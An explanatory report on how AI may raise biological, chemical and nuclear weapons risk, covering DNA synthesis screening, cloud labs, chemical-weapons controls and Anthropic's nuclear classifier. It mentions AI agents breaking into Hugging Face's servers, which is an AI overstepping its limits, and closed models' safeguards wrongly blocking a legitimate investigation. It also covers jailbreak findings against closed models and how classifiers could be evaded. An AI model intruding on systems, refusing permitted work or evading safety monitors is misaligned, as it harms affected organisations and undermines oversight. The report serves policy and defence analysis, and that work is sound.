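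In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and the chipmaker NVIDIA, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They argued that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use. One example comes from Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. After OpenAI's agents broke into its servers, the company tried to investigate with leading closed models, but the models' safeguards misclassified the work as an attack and blocked it, so Hugging Face used open models instead.

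This argument is weaker for biology. Defenders can often distribute a fix for a software flaw within days of finding it, but a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. Even in cybersecurity, as Zhang notes, an attacker needs to succeed only once, while a defender has to guard against everything. Better filters or trusted access would also have solved Hugging Face's problem if the company had arranged them before the attack.

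The essay on withholding open weights compares open release with offering the same model as a hosted service, rather than with having no model. Most users would get most of the benefit from either. For models capable enough to make biological attacks substantially more likely, the essay estimates that open weights would have to raise economic output by roughly 0.1% to 1% more than hosting does to justify the expected deaths, and argues that they probably would not. The estimate depends on how likely an attack is and how much a model contributes, which the laboratory evidence leaves very uncertain.

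Critics of the letter also point to national security. A CNAS commentary (2026) argues that Chinese open models have consistently weak safeguards and that the United States should act directly to hold back China's AI developers. Holding them back might lengthen the lag, but it would not affect American open models, whose safeguards users can also remove.

Closed models are not secure either. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the non-profit Far.ai found hundreds of ways to get past the safeguards of two closed models, xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the developer of a closed model can fix such weaknesses for every user at once. A developer of open weights can only publish a safer version, and people who want dangerous answers will keep the old one.

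The case for withholding weights is clearest for specialised tools trained on data about dangerous pathogens. Few people need their own copy, and a hosted version would serve most users about as well. Withholding the weights of general language models affects far more people, and the evidence of harm is weaker, so a developer should have test results that point to a specific danger before it gives up the benefits of openness.

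## Can checks at DNA suppliers and automated laboratories stop what AI controls miss?

No AI company can ban someone who designs a virus with a downloaded model. But anyone who doesn't already have the virus needs DNA to make it, and laboratories usually order DNA from a company. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, by Murphy, Wheeler and Horvitz, calls this step a key choke point.

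A supplier can refuse a malicious customer's order, whereas a malicious user who approves an AI agent's actions is approving their own plan. The supplier also ships nothing until it has cleared the order. But it isn't fully independent, because it earns money only from the orders it accepts.

### From order to delivery

A customer orders DNA by sending the supplier a sequence written in the four letters of the genetic code. The supplier checks the sequence and the customer and can fill, delay or reject the order, as ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* explains.

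Suppose the virologist from the earlier example orders an influenza gene for her vaccine work. Under British guidance from October 2024, the supplier would verify her identity for every order, keep her details and ask her to update them every 18 months, according to *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. She should say in advance if her order contains a "sequence of concern", a stretch of DNA linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin, and show a legitimate use for it. For some regulated organisms, she would also have to prove that she is legally allowed to have the sequence.

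Software then compares her sequence with databases of dangerous ones. Many matches don't indicate danger, because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives. The 2024 American framework therefore let suppliers exempt sequences that matched a regulated organism but posed no known risk of disease or poisoning, as the Center for Health Security (2025) at Johns Hopkins explains. This saves work but relies on scientists correctly judging which sequences are harmless.

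If the software flags the order, a person decides whether the match matters and whether the virologist has a good reason for wanting the gene. This reviewer is better placed to judge than one at an AI company, because the supplier has the exact sequence and a delivery address and can call the university before shipping anything. The reviewer might still approve an order from a malicious insider.

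A reviewer who is still worried can refuse the order and report it. The report may do more good than the refusal, because refusal alone doesn't stop the customer from trying another supplier.

#### Cost and coverage

Suppliers rarely publish how many orders they flag or what the reviews cost, so outsiders can only guess at the burden. As an invented example, a supplier that fills 10,000 orders a month, flags 1% of them and spends two hours on each flag would need 200 hours of review a month, slightly more than one full-time job. At $75 an hour, that would cost $15,000, or $1.50 per order. The example suggests that review need not be very expensive if the software flags few orders. If it flagged 10%, the cost would be $15 per order, and a competitor that skipped the checks could charge less and deliver faster.

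Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, agree to screen orders and, by the group's own figure, account for about 80% of the world's gene synthesis capacity. That figure doesn't show whether the small companies that make up the rest screen their orders, and an attacker needs only one supplier that doesn't.

In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad and colleagues (2026) set out Sentinel Bio's targets for 2030. Sentinel Bio, which funds biosecurity projects, wants more than 80% of companies that sell synthetic DNA or the machines that make it to screen both orders and customers. It also wants 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests, while DNA stays cheap and easy to get for legitimate customers.

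Another of their targets is "strategic ambiguity", which means that an attacker can't easily find out which suppliers might let an order through. This is sensible, but it discourages regulators from publishing each supplier's test results. Without those results, honest suppliers would find it harder to prove that they screen better than their competitors. A reasonable compromise would be to publish industry averages and give individual results only to regulators.

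### How well does screening work?

The best-known recent test used proteins redesigned by AI. Screening software looks for resemblance to known dangerous sequences, but AI design tools can produce proteins with different sequences that may still work the same way. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used openly available design software to create variants of proteins of concern, then ran them through the screening tools that suppliers use, which failed to detect thousands of them.

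The team, which included people from screening companies and DNA suppliers, then wrote updates for the tools. EA Crux Project's *Bioweapons*, a secondary summary, gives a detection rate of about 97% after the updates. Wittmann and colleagues claim a great improvement specifically for variants more likely to keep the original protein's function, so the 97% probably doesn't apply to every possible design. Even at that rate, the tools would miss about 30 of every 1,000 such variants.

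The gap was real but easy to overstate. The researchers ran their tests entirely on computers and did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous, as Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* points out. Someone who got a variant past the software would still have to find out whether it worked. The screening companies also released their fixes before the paper appeared.

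A fix for one generation of design tools may not work for the next. According to one expert response collected by the Science Media Centre, screening software checks for known proteins of concern, and predicting which future synthetic proteins will be dangerous remains a major challenge. CSIS's *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism* warns that fixed lists will not be enough once novel organisms are easy to design. It considers that capability well beyond current AI systems but possibly closer than it seems. In August 2026, researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute published AI-designed genomes for 16 working viruses. These viruses infect only bacteria, so they pose no comparable threat, but they show that AI can help design whole viruses.

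Good software also doesn't help if a supplier fails to use it properly. In a test reported in 2024, Kevin Esvelt's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) worked with the FBI to place orders that should have raised questions at 38 suppliers, and 36 of them shipped the orders. This is more worrying than the result on AI-designed proteins because it involved companies' actual decisions and didn't depend on advanced AI. But the test predates the current American rules, so suppliers may respond differently now.

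Suppliers can disagree even when they all screen conscientiously. *Developing a Common Global Baseline for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that companies have drawn up their own lists of concerning sequences, so one might flag an order that another would fill. A common list would remove many of these differences, but a mistake in it would affect every supplier at once.

### Laboratories that customers never enter

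Having DNA is not enough to carry out an experiment, and the novices in the 2025 laboratory trial mostly failed even though the researchers supplied their DNA. A cloud laboratory could in principle do some of the practical work for such novices. Customers send it a protocol, or list of experimental steps, over the internet, and its machines and technicians carry out the steps.

Cloud laboratories say that they review all planned experiments and can flag or reject any that look illegal or dangerous, according to an article reposted by softnews. They also argue that they can monitor customers more easily than a traditional laboratory because they have a digital record of everything that happens. Philippa Lentzos, a biosecurity expert at King's College London, is less confident, noting that the laboratories say they work only with trusted partners but are also "very keen to open up their market".

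Few outsiders have checked what cloud laboratory operators do in practice. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium (2025), a network of European research institutes, warns that these laboratories could become targets for illicit procurement, foreign acquisition and technology theft, and that their awareness of these risks "varies significantly". Uneven awareness doesn't mean that many would accept a dangerous job. Nobody appears to have published a survey of how many operators verify every customer, employ a biosecurity reviewer or have ever turned down an experiment.

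There also seems to be no common standard for what customers must disclose. *No there are not hundreds of cloud labs in biology*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes that cloud laboratory operators follow DNA suppliers in screening requests for hazardous features and verifying customers, with standards or laws to make sure they do. The essay doesn't rank cloud laboratories among the top biological risks, but it takes seriously the possibility that someone could use one to gather data for making a pathogen more dangerous.

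The protocols that customers send to automated laboratories are harder to screen than DNA orders. A DNA supplier can compare an ordered sequence with a list of dangerous ones, but growing cells and purifying proteins are routine steps in both vaccine research and weapons work. A laboratory's reviewer therefore needs to know which organism is involved, where the samples came from and what the whole project is for. If the customer wants only the data, a delivery address won't help the reviewer check who they are.

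In other ways the laboratory has more control than a DNA supplier. It keeps the samples, sees the results as they come in and can stop an experiment halfway through. If it serves a few dozen organisations, its staff can get to know them. That becomes harder as the business grows, which is a good reason to settle the disclosure rules while the industry is still small.

### When an AI agent places the order

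AI systems can already direct experiments in automated laboratories. Hindustan Times reports that in 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to one and tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures in six rounds. The ingredient cost of a standard test protein fell from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running.

When an AI agent places an order, a supplier's check is more reliable than approval by the user because it never depended on the requester's judgement. The supplier can compare the sequence with the same databases whether a person or a program sent it. Checking the customer becomes harder, since the verified account holder may never have seen the order. Suppliers could deal with this by requiring a named person to take responsibility for everything an agent submits.

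The number of mixtures is a bigger problem. With 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, or about 6,000 per round, a reviewer who spent one minute on each would need 100 hours per round, and nobody will do that carefully. It makes more sense for a reviewer to approve limits in advance, such as which organisms and ingredients the agent may use and in what quantities, and for the laboratory's software to block anything outside them. The laboratory has to enforce these limits itself because customers could change any limits set on their own computers.

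Agents can also write convincing project descriptions, so reviewers still need confirmation from the university. But agents often leave a detailed record of how they arrived at a design. *Prioritizing Feasible and Impactful Actions to Enable Secure AI Development* (Dettman, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) lists checking such logs before DNA synthesis as one of the seven most feasible and useful strategies. The logs might show a supplier that the agent behind an innocent-looking order had spent days on something worrying. Companies would be reluctant to hand over logs containing unpublished research, and a user who runs an open-weight model can delete or falsify them. The company hosting the model could instead confirm that it had seen no warning signs, which would reveal less and be harder to fake, but people who use downloaded models could not get this confirmation.

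### Which rules are binding?

American screening policy has changed several times. The government issued voluntary guidance in 2010, and HHS's *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023) updated it. President Biden then made screening a condition of federal research funding, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework. The replacement came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months after the deadline.

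The new U.S. policy requires anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research to buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. According to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, these suppliers must verify customers, screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the letters of the sequence), report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Under the old framework, suppliers largely vouched for their own compliance. Now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will maintain the list of concerning sequences, verify the screening tools, and run mock attacks on both the tools and the suppliers.

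The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the customer's own laboratory. Earlier American policy encouraged manufacturers to check who bought them. In AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025), James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, one of the researchers on the AI-designed proteins study, described such checks as part of a system with several layers. The current policy requires the machines to block any job that a verified screening tool hasn't authorised, apart from limited offline use under approved conditions. This restores an outside check on buyers, who would otherwise be both customer and supplier.

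A researcher who breaks the rules can immediately lose their funding and become ineligible for more for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against the whole institution. But the policy is a condition of federal funding, so it does not bind private laboratories, companies or individuals who receive none. A future administration can also change it.

| Place | What is binding | What is voluntary or missing |
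|---|---|---|
| United States | Federally funded researchers must buy from certified suppliers, with full effect from October 2027 | No duty to screen orders from buyers without federal funding |
| United Kingdom | Laws on access to certain dangerous organisms | The screening guidance of October 2024 for suppliers and users |
| European Union | Controls on dual-use exports and biosafety duties | No fully harmonised duty to screen |
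| France | Rules on hazardous microorganisms that also cover synthetic DNA | No guidance on how suppliers should screen |

A binding law is not enough by itself. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that France added synthetic DNA to its legal controls but never told suppliers how to check an order. Britain gave suppliers detailed instructions, but the law does not require them to follow these. The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025 that includes biosecurity duties for suppliers, but in July 2026 *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* still found no fully harmonised requirement across the EU. An international standard for screening, ISO 20688-2, has existed since 2024, but *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* explains that no country has to adopt it.

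#### What the American policy leaves open

Experts have mostly welcomed the new American policy as a partial step. Drew Endy, a bioengineer at Stanford, calls the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*), but he doubts that NIST will have enough money to do so much work so quickly. Esvelt expects the policy to make misuse harder but thinks some of its key wording is vague. He hopes suppliers will respond by screening all their customers.

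That could happen, because a company that sells to both public and private laboratories may find one procedure simpler than two. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggest that the rules could spread abroad in a similar way, since foreign suppliers will need to meet them to reach American customers. But a supplier with no federally funded customers gains nothing from certification, and someone with bad intentions would have good reason to seek out such a supplier. ChinaTalk estimates that about 34% of the world's DNA suppliers are in China, and calls for putting screening on the agenda for American–Chinese talks on AI.

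Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that the policy doesn't cover older benchtop machines. It only encourages manufacturers to buy them back or offer trade-ins. She also notes that scientists can alter DNA in many ways without ordering it, so screening does little about a laboratory that already holds dangerous samples. The bird flu researcher's group in Anthropic's September report probably held such samples.

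Congress could close the gap for private buyers. *Cotton, Klobuchar Introduce Bill to Establish Federal Biotech Security Framework* (2026), from Senator Tom Cotton's office, announced a bipartisan bill that would require gene synthesis companies to screen all orders and customers. The bill includes audits and fines of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations, according to PolicyRisk's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). It would also support ways of spotting suspicious combinations of orders without exposing customers' private designs. The House has its own bill, and neither has become law.

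Mandatory screening by DNA suppliers has unusually broad support. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in favour of it in June 2026, and major American DNA manufacturers have endorsed a law covering the whole market. AI companies give up little by supporting it, since most of the cost would fall on the suppliers. But the suppliers have a commercial reason to support a universal rule, because it would stop competitors from saving money by skipping the checks.

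### RAND's nine measures

Because each of these checks has gaps, RAND's strategy of August 2026 combines nine measures. RAND considered what different kinds of attacker can do at each step from first idea to finished weapon, and where a safeguard could slow them down. Axios groups the measures by four aims: managing access to dangerous information, disrupting access to materials, detecting signs of misuse, and deterring people from trying. Controls on biological data and AI tools fall under the first aim, and DNA screening falls under the second. RAND counts preparation for outbreaks as deterrence.

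RAND doesn't expect all nine to work on everyone. Homeland Security Newswire's *Building a Defense-in-Depth Biosecurity Strategy for the AI Era* summarises RAND's view that individuals with few resources might fail to get information or materials, but states and other well-resourced groups "might be immune to access controls". A state can make its own DNA, train its own staff and run its own models. RAND would try to persuade such groups that an attack would cost too much and achieve too little.

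#### How layers multiply

Layers of protection look very strong if they fail independently. Suppose an attacker has to get past an AI company, a DNA supplier and an automated laboratory, and each stops 80% of attackers (an invented figure). Then 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, would get past all three, which is eight attackers in every 1,000.

Real failures are rarely independent, because the same money, skill and credentials help an attacker at every check. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 attackers are novices with a 12% chance of getting past each check, and 100 are capable people with a 92% chance. Each check on its own still stops 80% of all attackers, but many more get past all the checks than if the failures were independent.

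| | Number of attackers | Chance of passing one check | Chance of passing all three | Expected number who pass all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 900 | 12% | 0.17% | 1.6 |
| Capable attackers | 100 | 92% | 77.9% | 77.9 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 20% | 7.9% | 79.4 |

About ten times as many attackers get through as the simple multiplication predicted, and 98% of them are capable. The checks have worked very well against novices but hardly at all against the people most likely to finish a weapon. A virologist who misused a real job could get through, because the same employer and publications would reassure the AI company, the supplier and the laboratory.

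A fourth check of the same kind would reduce the number of people who get through only from about 79 to 72. A different kind of measure, such as an intelligence service noticing the project, would reduce it to about 40 if it stopped half of those who passed the first three checks. This is the best argument for RAND's emphasis on detection and deterrence, and for asking whether each new safeguard would stop the people the existing ones miss.

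The multiplication also assumes that attackers get one try at each check. If five suppliers each refuse a dangerous order 90% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, an attacker who tries all five has a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of getting it filled. If the first refusal triggered a warning that reached the other four in time for them to refuse too, the chance would fall to 10%. Raising every supplier's refusal rate to 95% without sharing warnings would only reduce it to 23%, so sharing can help more than a modest improvement in suppliers' software.

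RAND calls for central infrastructure to extend this kind of sharing across the whole system. Someone who tries several AI models, DNA suppliers and equipment sellers may look harmless to each company but suspicious to anyone who sees the full pattern. A database of biologists' orders and AI conversations would seriously intrude on their privacy, be a tempting target for spies and produce many false alarms about scientists who shop around. Limiting it to refused or unresolved orders would avoid much of this, but it would miss attackers whose orders all looked ordinary.

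## What differs for chemical and nuclear weapons?

Making a chemical or nuclear weapon doesn't require ordering DNA, so the checks at DNA suppliers don't apply to either. But governments have controlled the ingredients of both for decades, nuclear ones much more tightly than chemical ones. The harder the ingredients are to get, the less an attacker gains from better information, and the less an AI company can prevent by withholding it.

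### Controls on chemical ingredients

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. It has 193 member countries, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects their chemical industries. The ban covers any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, so a newly invented poison is illegal for that purpose even if it isn't on the treaty's lists.

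The treaty also lists chemicals in three schedules, which determine what countries must declare and what inspectors examine. Many of these chemicals are precursors, ingredients someone could use to make a weapon.

| Schedule | What it covers | Main rules |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemicals developed as weapons and their closest precursors, with few or no peaceful uses | A country may hold at most one tonne in total, for purposes such as medical research and protection |
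| 2 | Toxic chemicals and precursors with some commercial uses | Plants declare amounts above a threshold of one tonne or less; members generally may not export to non-members |
| 3 | Chemicals that industry makes in large quantities | Plants declare production above 30 tonnes a year; exports to non-members need a certificate of intended use |

The negotiators chose declaration thresholds that would reveal a national weapons programme. A terrorist group could do serious harm with far smaller amounts, so the declarations offer little protection against such a group.

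Export licences work more like the check at a DNA supplier. In the 1980s Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran, after buying many of the ingredients through ordinary trade. Several exporting countries responded by forming the Australia Group, whose members are now 42 countries and the European Union. They require companies to get a licence to export any of more than 80 precursors. A government official considers who is buying the chemical and why, and can refuse the licence without losing money, unlike a reviewer employed by the seller.

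Sales within a country often get less scrutiny. Britain requires members of the public to have a licence for certain poisons and some ingredients of explosives, and it requires sellers to report suspicious purchases. The European Union has a similar rule for ingredients of explosives and gives sellers 24 hours to report. Even if a chatbot has advised the customer, a seller may notice that they want an odd quantity or can't explain what the chemical is for. But manufacturers buy many of the same chemicals to make pesticides, plastics and medicines, so a group with a convincing front company can look like any other customer.

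### What limited Aum Shinrikyo?

Aum Shinrikyo, a rich Japanese cult whose members included trained chemists, bought its supplies through companies it controlled. In June 1994 it released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto. Olson (1999), in *Aum Shinrikyo*, explains that the target was a dormitory housing three judges who were hearing a lawsuit. In March 1995 the cult released sarin on five trains in the Tokyo subway. *Modelling Mass Casualty Decontamination Systems Informed by Field Exercise Data* reports seven dead and about 600 affected in Matsumoto, and 12 dead and about 5,500 ill in Tokyo. Some later counts are slightly higher.

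A team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, interviewed former members of the cult and concluded that chemical weapons were more accessible to terrorists than biological ones, according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011). The cult could buy what it needed on the open market, and its chemists used familiar methods. Its lead biologist, however, was a virologist with little experience of the bacteria he was trying to grow. The cult's chemical weapons killed people, but its biological weapons are not known to have killed anyone.

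Even the cult's chemical programme fell far short of its plans. The cult built a factory to make sarin by the tonne, but it never worked as intended. In January 1995 a newspaper reported that police had found traces of sarin near the cult's compound, and the cult destroyed most of its stock. Its chemists then made the sarin for the Tokyo attack in a hurry, and it was impure. Purer sarin would probably have killed many more people.

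The cult's leaders caused some of these problems. CNAS reports that they exaggerated the progress of their projects to please the founder, Shoko Asahara. Nehorayoff, Ash and Smith (2016), who studied the cult's chemical and nuclear efforts, also blame unchecked fantasies, ideological constraints and capricious leadership. Better technical information would have fixed few of these failings.

The chemists made a small amount of sarin without AI, so a modern model would probably have added little to their knowledge of how to do that. It might have helped them more with fixing the repeated problems at their factory. Restricting a model's help with large-scale production and troubleshooting therefore seems more useful than hiding basic facts about nerve agents, which have been public for decades.

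People outside the cult had more power to stop it. Danzig's team called the police "remarkably lax", yet found that occasional police action made the cult shelve its weapons programmes several times. Its suppliers might also have raised the alarm, but Japan had no law against making sarin until April 1995, and the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force. Today's rules would hinder a similar group, although export licensing would not cover purchases from a domestic supplier.

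### What has the OPCW concluded about AI?

*Artificial Intelligence*, a March 2026 report by a working group of the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board, concludes that AI is already changing areas of chemistry that matter to the Chemical Weapons Convention. AI tools can propose a series of reactions to make a chosen molecule, select the ingredients and suggest suitable conditions. Chemists used to need long experience for much of this, so the tools could reduce the time and expertise needed to make a toxic chemical.

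A plan doesn't supply a weapon's ingredients, but it can change which ones an attacker needs. The group is concerned that AI might find ways to make known chemical weapons from unscheduled precursors. This would be more serious than repeating a published method, because it could help an attacker avoid controls on materials as well as save time.

The OPCW group recommends using the same tools to look for these gaps before an attacker finds them. Officials could then add chemicals to the schedules or warn suppliers. But a list of ways around the treaty would be dangerous, so the OPCW would have to restrict access to its results at least as carefully as it expects software companies to restrict theirs.

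The group also wants a human in the loop when AI processes countries' declarations. Software would translate the documents and extract the data, and an expert would review, correct and approve every record. The expert would work for the OPCW rather than the declaring country, but could judge only what that country declared. An inspector or an intelligence service would have to find any undeclared factory.

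#### Software on the user's own computer

Some of the software that designs molecules or plans how to make them is open source, and anyone can install it. The OPCW group notes that such tools can run locally, and that some hosted services do little or nothing to verify their users. As with open-weight models, the developers of local tools can't see or block what users do with them. Restricting chatbots does not restrict access to this software, though a chatbot may make it easier for a beginner to use.

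In a widely cited 2022 study, Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues redirected a commercial drug-discovery model towards toxic molecules. The model generated tens of thousands of structures that it predicted would be highly toxic, some of them related to known chemical weapons. The researchers did not make any of these molecules, so they could not say how many were stable, practical to produce or as toxic as predicted. A list of untested candidates is of limited use to a terrorist group, since Aum struggled to produce even a well-known agent in quantity. A state with good laboratories could do more with the list, especially if it wanted a substance that inspectors would not recognise.

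The group's suggested warning signs include unusual patterns of requests on chemistry platforms and the use of anonymous connections for sensitive questions. A company that hosts the software could look for both, but neither would appear if the user ran it locally. Suppliers can notice another of the signs, buying toxic chemicals without a legitimate reason, whichever software the customer used.

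The group wants the OPCW to keep a list of companies and projects that offer such tools, with special attention to those that don't verify users. The OPCW could then warn them about the risks and encourage better controls, but it would have to rely on persuasion because it has no mandate to govern the misuse of AI.

#### When the AI runs the experiment

Some AI systems can plan a chemical experiment and then operate the equipment. In *Emergent autonomous scientific research capabilities of large language models* (2023), Boiko, MacKnight and Gomes tested the safeguards of an early one, later named Coscientist, by asking it to make 11 substances, including illegal drugs and known chemical weapons. It offered a plan for four and refused seven, five of them only after looking up the substance. The system used GPT-4, so the result is weak evidence about current models, and 11 requests are too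 few to give a reliable refusal rate. But the system went much further with some dangerous requests than with others, which shows that a chemistry agent's safeguards need their own tests.

ChemCrow, another chemistry agent from 2023, has a tool that compares requested molecules with lists of controlled chemicals and stops the work if it finds a match. This resembles the screening of DNA orders and has a similar weakness. The OPCW group says that thousands of possible relatives of known chemical weapons may be similarly lethal but fall outside current controls.

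Remote laboratories could also weaken the controls on precursors, because a customer who sends in a design never has to buy the chemicals if the laboratory supplies them. The group warns that monitoring purchases would then give only a partial picture. It considers controls on who can log in and submit jobs, with records of both, increasingly important additions. It also cites a RAND study that identified 15 organisations running cloud laboratories. If that count is roughly complete, officials could talk to all of them, which they could never do with everyone who downloads a program.

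### Why is fissile material the main nuclear barrier?

A nuclear weapon needs fissile material, in practice plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Making either requires large, expensive plants, and much of the equipment comes from a few specialised companies. Nobody can openly buy the material for a bomb, whereas factories buy many chemical precursors by the tonne for ordinary purposes.

This gives human checks several chances to work. Governments guard their stocks and license exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) compare countries' records of nuclear material with what they find, and use seals and cameras to detect whether anyone has moved material between visits. These checks don't depend on what a suspect has learned from an AI model.

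Libya's experience shows that a nuclear weapon design is of little use without fissile material. Libya secretly bought enrichment equipment and weapon design documents from a network run by the Pakistani engineer Abdul Qadeer Khan. When it gave up its programme in December 2003, it was still far from having enough fissile material for a bomb. The documents were also incomplete, so lack of material may not have been its only problem.

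The Khan network also got past some of the checks. A Malaysian company made thousands of parts for Libya's enrichment programme and said it had believed they were for the oil and gas industry. If so, its managers were unknowingly helping a weapons programme, as some Biopreparat staff did in the Soviet Union. Export officials therefore can't rely on a buyer's or seller's account of where specialised equipment will end up.

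Terrorist groups have found fissile material even harder to get. *Aum Shinrikyo, Al Qaeda, and the Kinshasa Reactor*, by Daly, Parachini and Rosenau, found that large resources, and even sanctuary in a state, do not guarantee success, and that swindlers have cheated sophisticated buyers. Russian officials also seemed less corrupt, and Russian nuclear materials more secure, than many Western analysts had claimed. However, IAEA inspections failed to prevent the loss of fuel from a reactor. Daly and colleagues conclude that strict control of weapons, materials and expertise reduces terrorists' opportunities.

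### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the Lawrence Livermore laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, began testing how well secrecy protected the design of a bomb. It asked two young physicists, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a credible weapon using only unclassified sources. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The project was called the Nth Country Experiment because officials worried that an unknown number of other countries might get the bomb.

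According to the National Security Archive (2025), which has published the declassified records, the laboratory tried to avoid helping the physicists by having them and their supervising committee communicate only in writing, so that a surprised expression couldn't give anything away. The experiment was supposed to last a year but took about three. In April 1967 the laboratory gave the design a hypothetical test. Dobson later recalled being told that the weapon would have made "a pretty impressive bang", about the size of the one at Hiroshima.

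The physicists put about three person-years of work into the design. Producing the plutonium for such weapons would have taken several hundred employees. One estimate in the project's report was that the facilities would cost $60 million to build, or very roughly $600 million today, and about $10 million a year to run. These estimates are old, but they show that a country would have had to spend most of its money on producing plutonium.

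The result is strong evidence that secrecy alone could not keep a capable government from designing a weapon, but much weaker evidence about terrorists or amateurs. James Frank, a weapons designer who oversaw the project, doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, because these three were among the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had the laboratory's computers. They didn't build anything, so the experiment didn't test the practical skills needed to turn a design into a working device.

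An AI model might now shorten the search for sources, which took up part of those three years. The US Department of Energy still withholds the project's bibliography, presumably because a good selection of public papers can be useful even if none of them is secret. That is a reasonable argument for keeping AI models from making the same selection. But a model's help with this would save an attacker time on a step that was already possible in 1967, and the attacker would still need plutonium.

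Selden thought a technically skilled terrorist group with a lot of resources could make a nuclear weapon. Keeping designs secret would matter most if such a group had already stolen the nuclear material, because the strongest barrier, getting the material, would then be gone.

### How did Anthropic build a nuclear classifier without sharing secrets?

Staff at an AI company that wants to block dangerous nuclear questions may not legally be allowed to know which details are most dangerous. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for America's nuclear weapons. NNSA experts tested Claude for dangerous answers in a top secret computing environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first such use of a leading AI model.

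After a year of testing, the NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that a conversation might be about developing a weapon rather than about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The NNSA wrote the list at a level of secrecy that allowed it to be shared with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier.

The two sides then had to check that the classifier worked. The NNSA could not reveal its secrets, and Anthropic did not want to hand over its users' conversations, so Anthropic took examples from the NNSA and generated hundreds of artificial requests, some harmful and some harmless. It ran them through the classifier, and the NNSA checked whether the results matched the correct labels. Anthropic then made changes and repeated the process.

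This gave Anthropic an outside judge with expertise it lacked, which is better than the company evaluating its own work. But if some warning signs were too secret to put on the list, Anthropic could not have built them into the classifier, and outsiders cannot find out how much this matters.

#### What the published accuracy shows

In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8% of the harmful requests and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. About 73% of the requests must have been harmful, because the misses were 5.2% of the harmful requests and 3.8% of all requests (3.8 ÷ 5.2 = 0.73).

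FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 artificial requests. If the test used 300, about 219 were harmful, of which the classifier missed 11, and 81 were harmless. The uncertainty interval for the detection rate would then run from about 91% to 97%. Although the classifier flagged none of the 81 harmless requests, its true false positive rate could still be nearly 4%. If dangerous requests are rare, that rate would produce far more false flags than real ones.

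These calculations also depend on real requests resembling the artificial ones. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* (2025), Anthropic used artificial requests both to train and to test the classifier. If the two sets were alike, the test mainly shows that the classifier learned the signs on the NNSA's list. It is much weaker evidence that the classifier would catch people who hide their purpose or ask about one small part of a project at a time.

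Anthropic then ran the classifier on a share of Claude's real traffic and soon found false positives. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about the news. A second system that summarises groups of flagged conversations classified these as harmless. Anthropic says the classifier still performed well, but gives no error rates for real traffic.

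The one successful catch that Anthropic describes was of testers on its own staff, who were sending deliberately alarming requests and did not know that the classifier was running. This was a useful surprise test, but someone trying to build a weapon would have more reason to be subtle. Anthropic planned to share its approach with other AI companies through the Frontier Model Forum, which would make it harder for a user stopped by one company to get the same help from another.

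Because fissile material is so hard to obtain, the classifier may be most useful for detecting people who are serious about a nuclear weapon while they are still looking for the material. That benefit would disappear if the company only blocked the request and nobody investigated.

### How much might AI add to a nuclear plot?

In 2023 an advisory board to the US State Department expected AI to lower the barriers to chemical and biological weapons. It was more hopeful about nuclear weapons because it thought AI could help the United States detect hostile programmes early (Nextgov, *AI can help predict nuclear threats, but also develop others faster*, 2023). AI can search satellite images and trade records for signs of the large plants needed to produce fissile material, whereas a small chemical workshop leaves far fewer signs.

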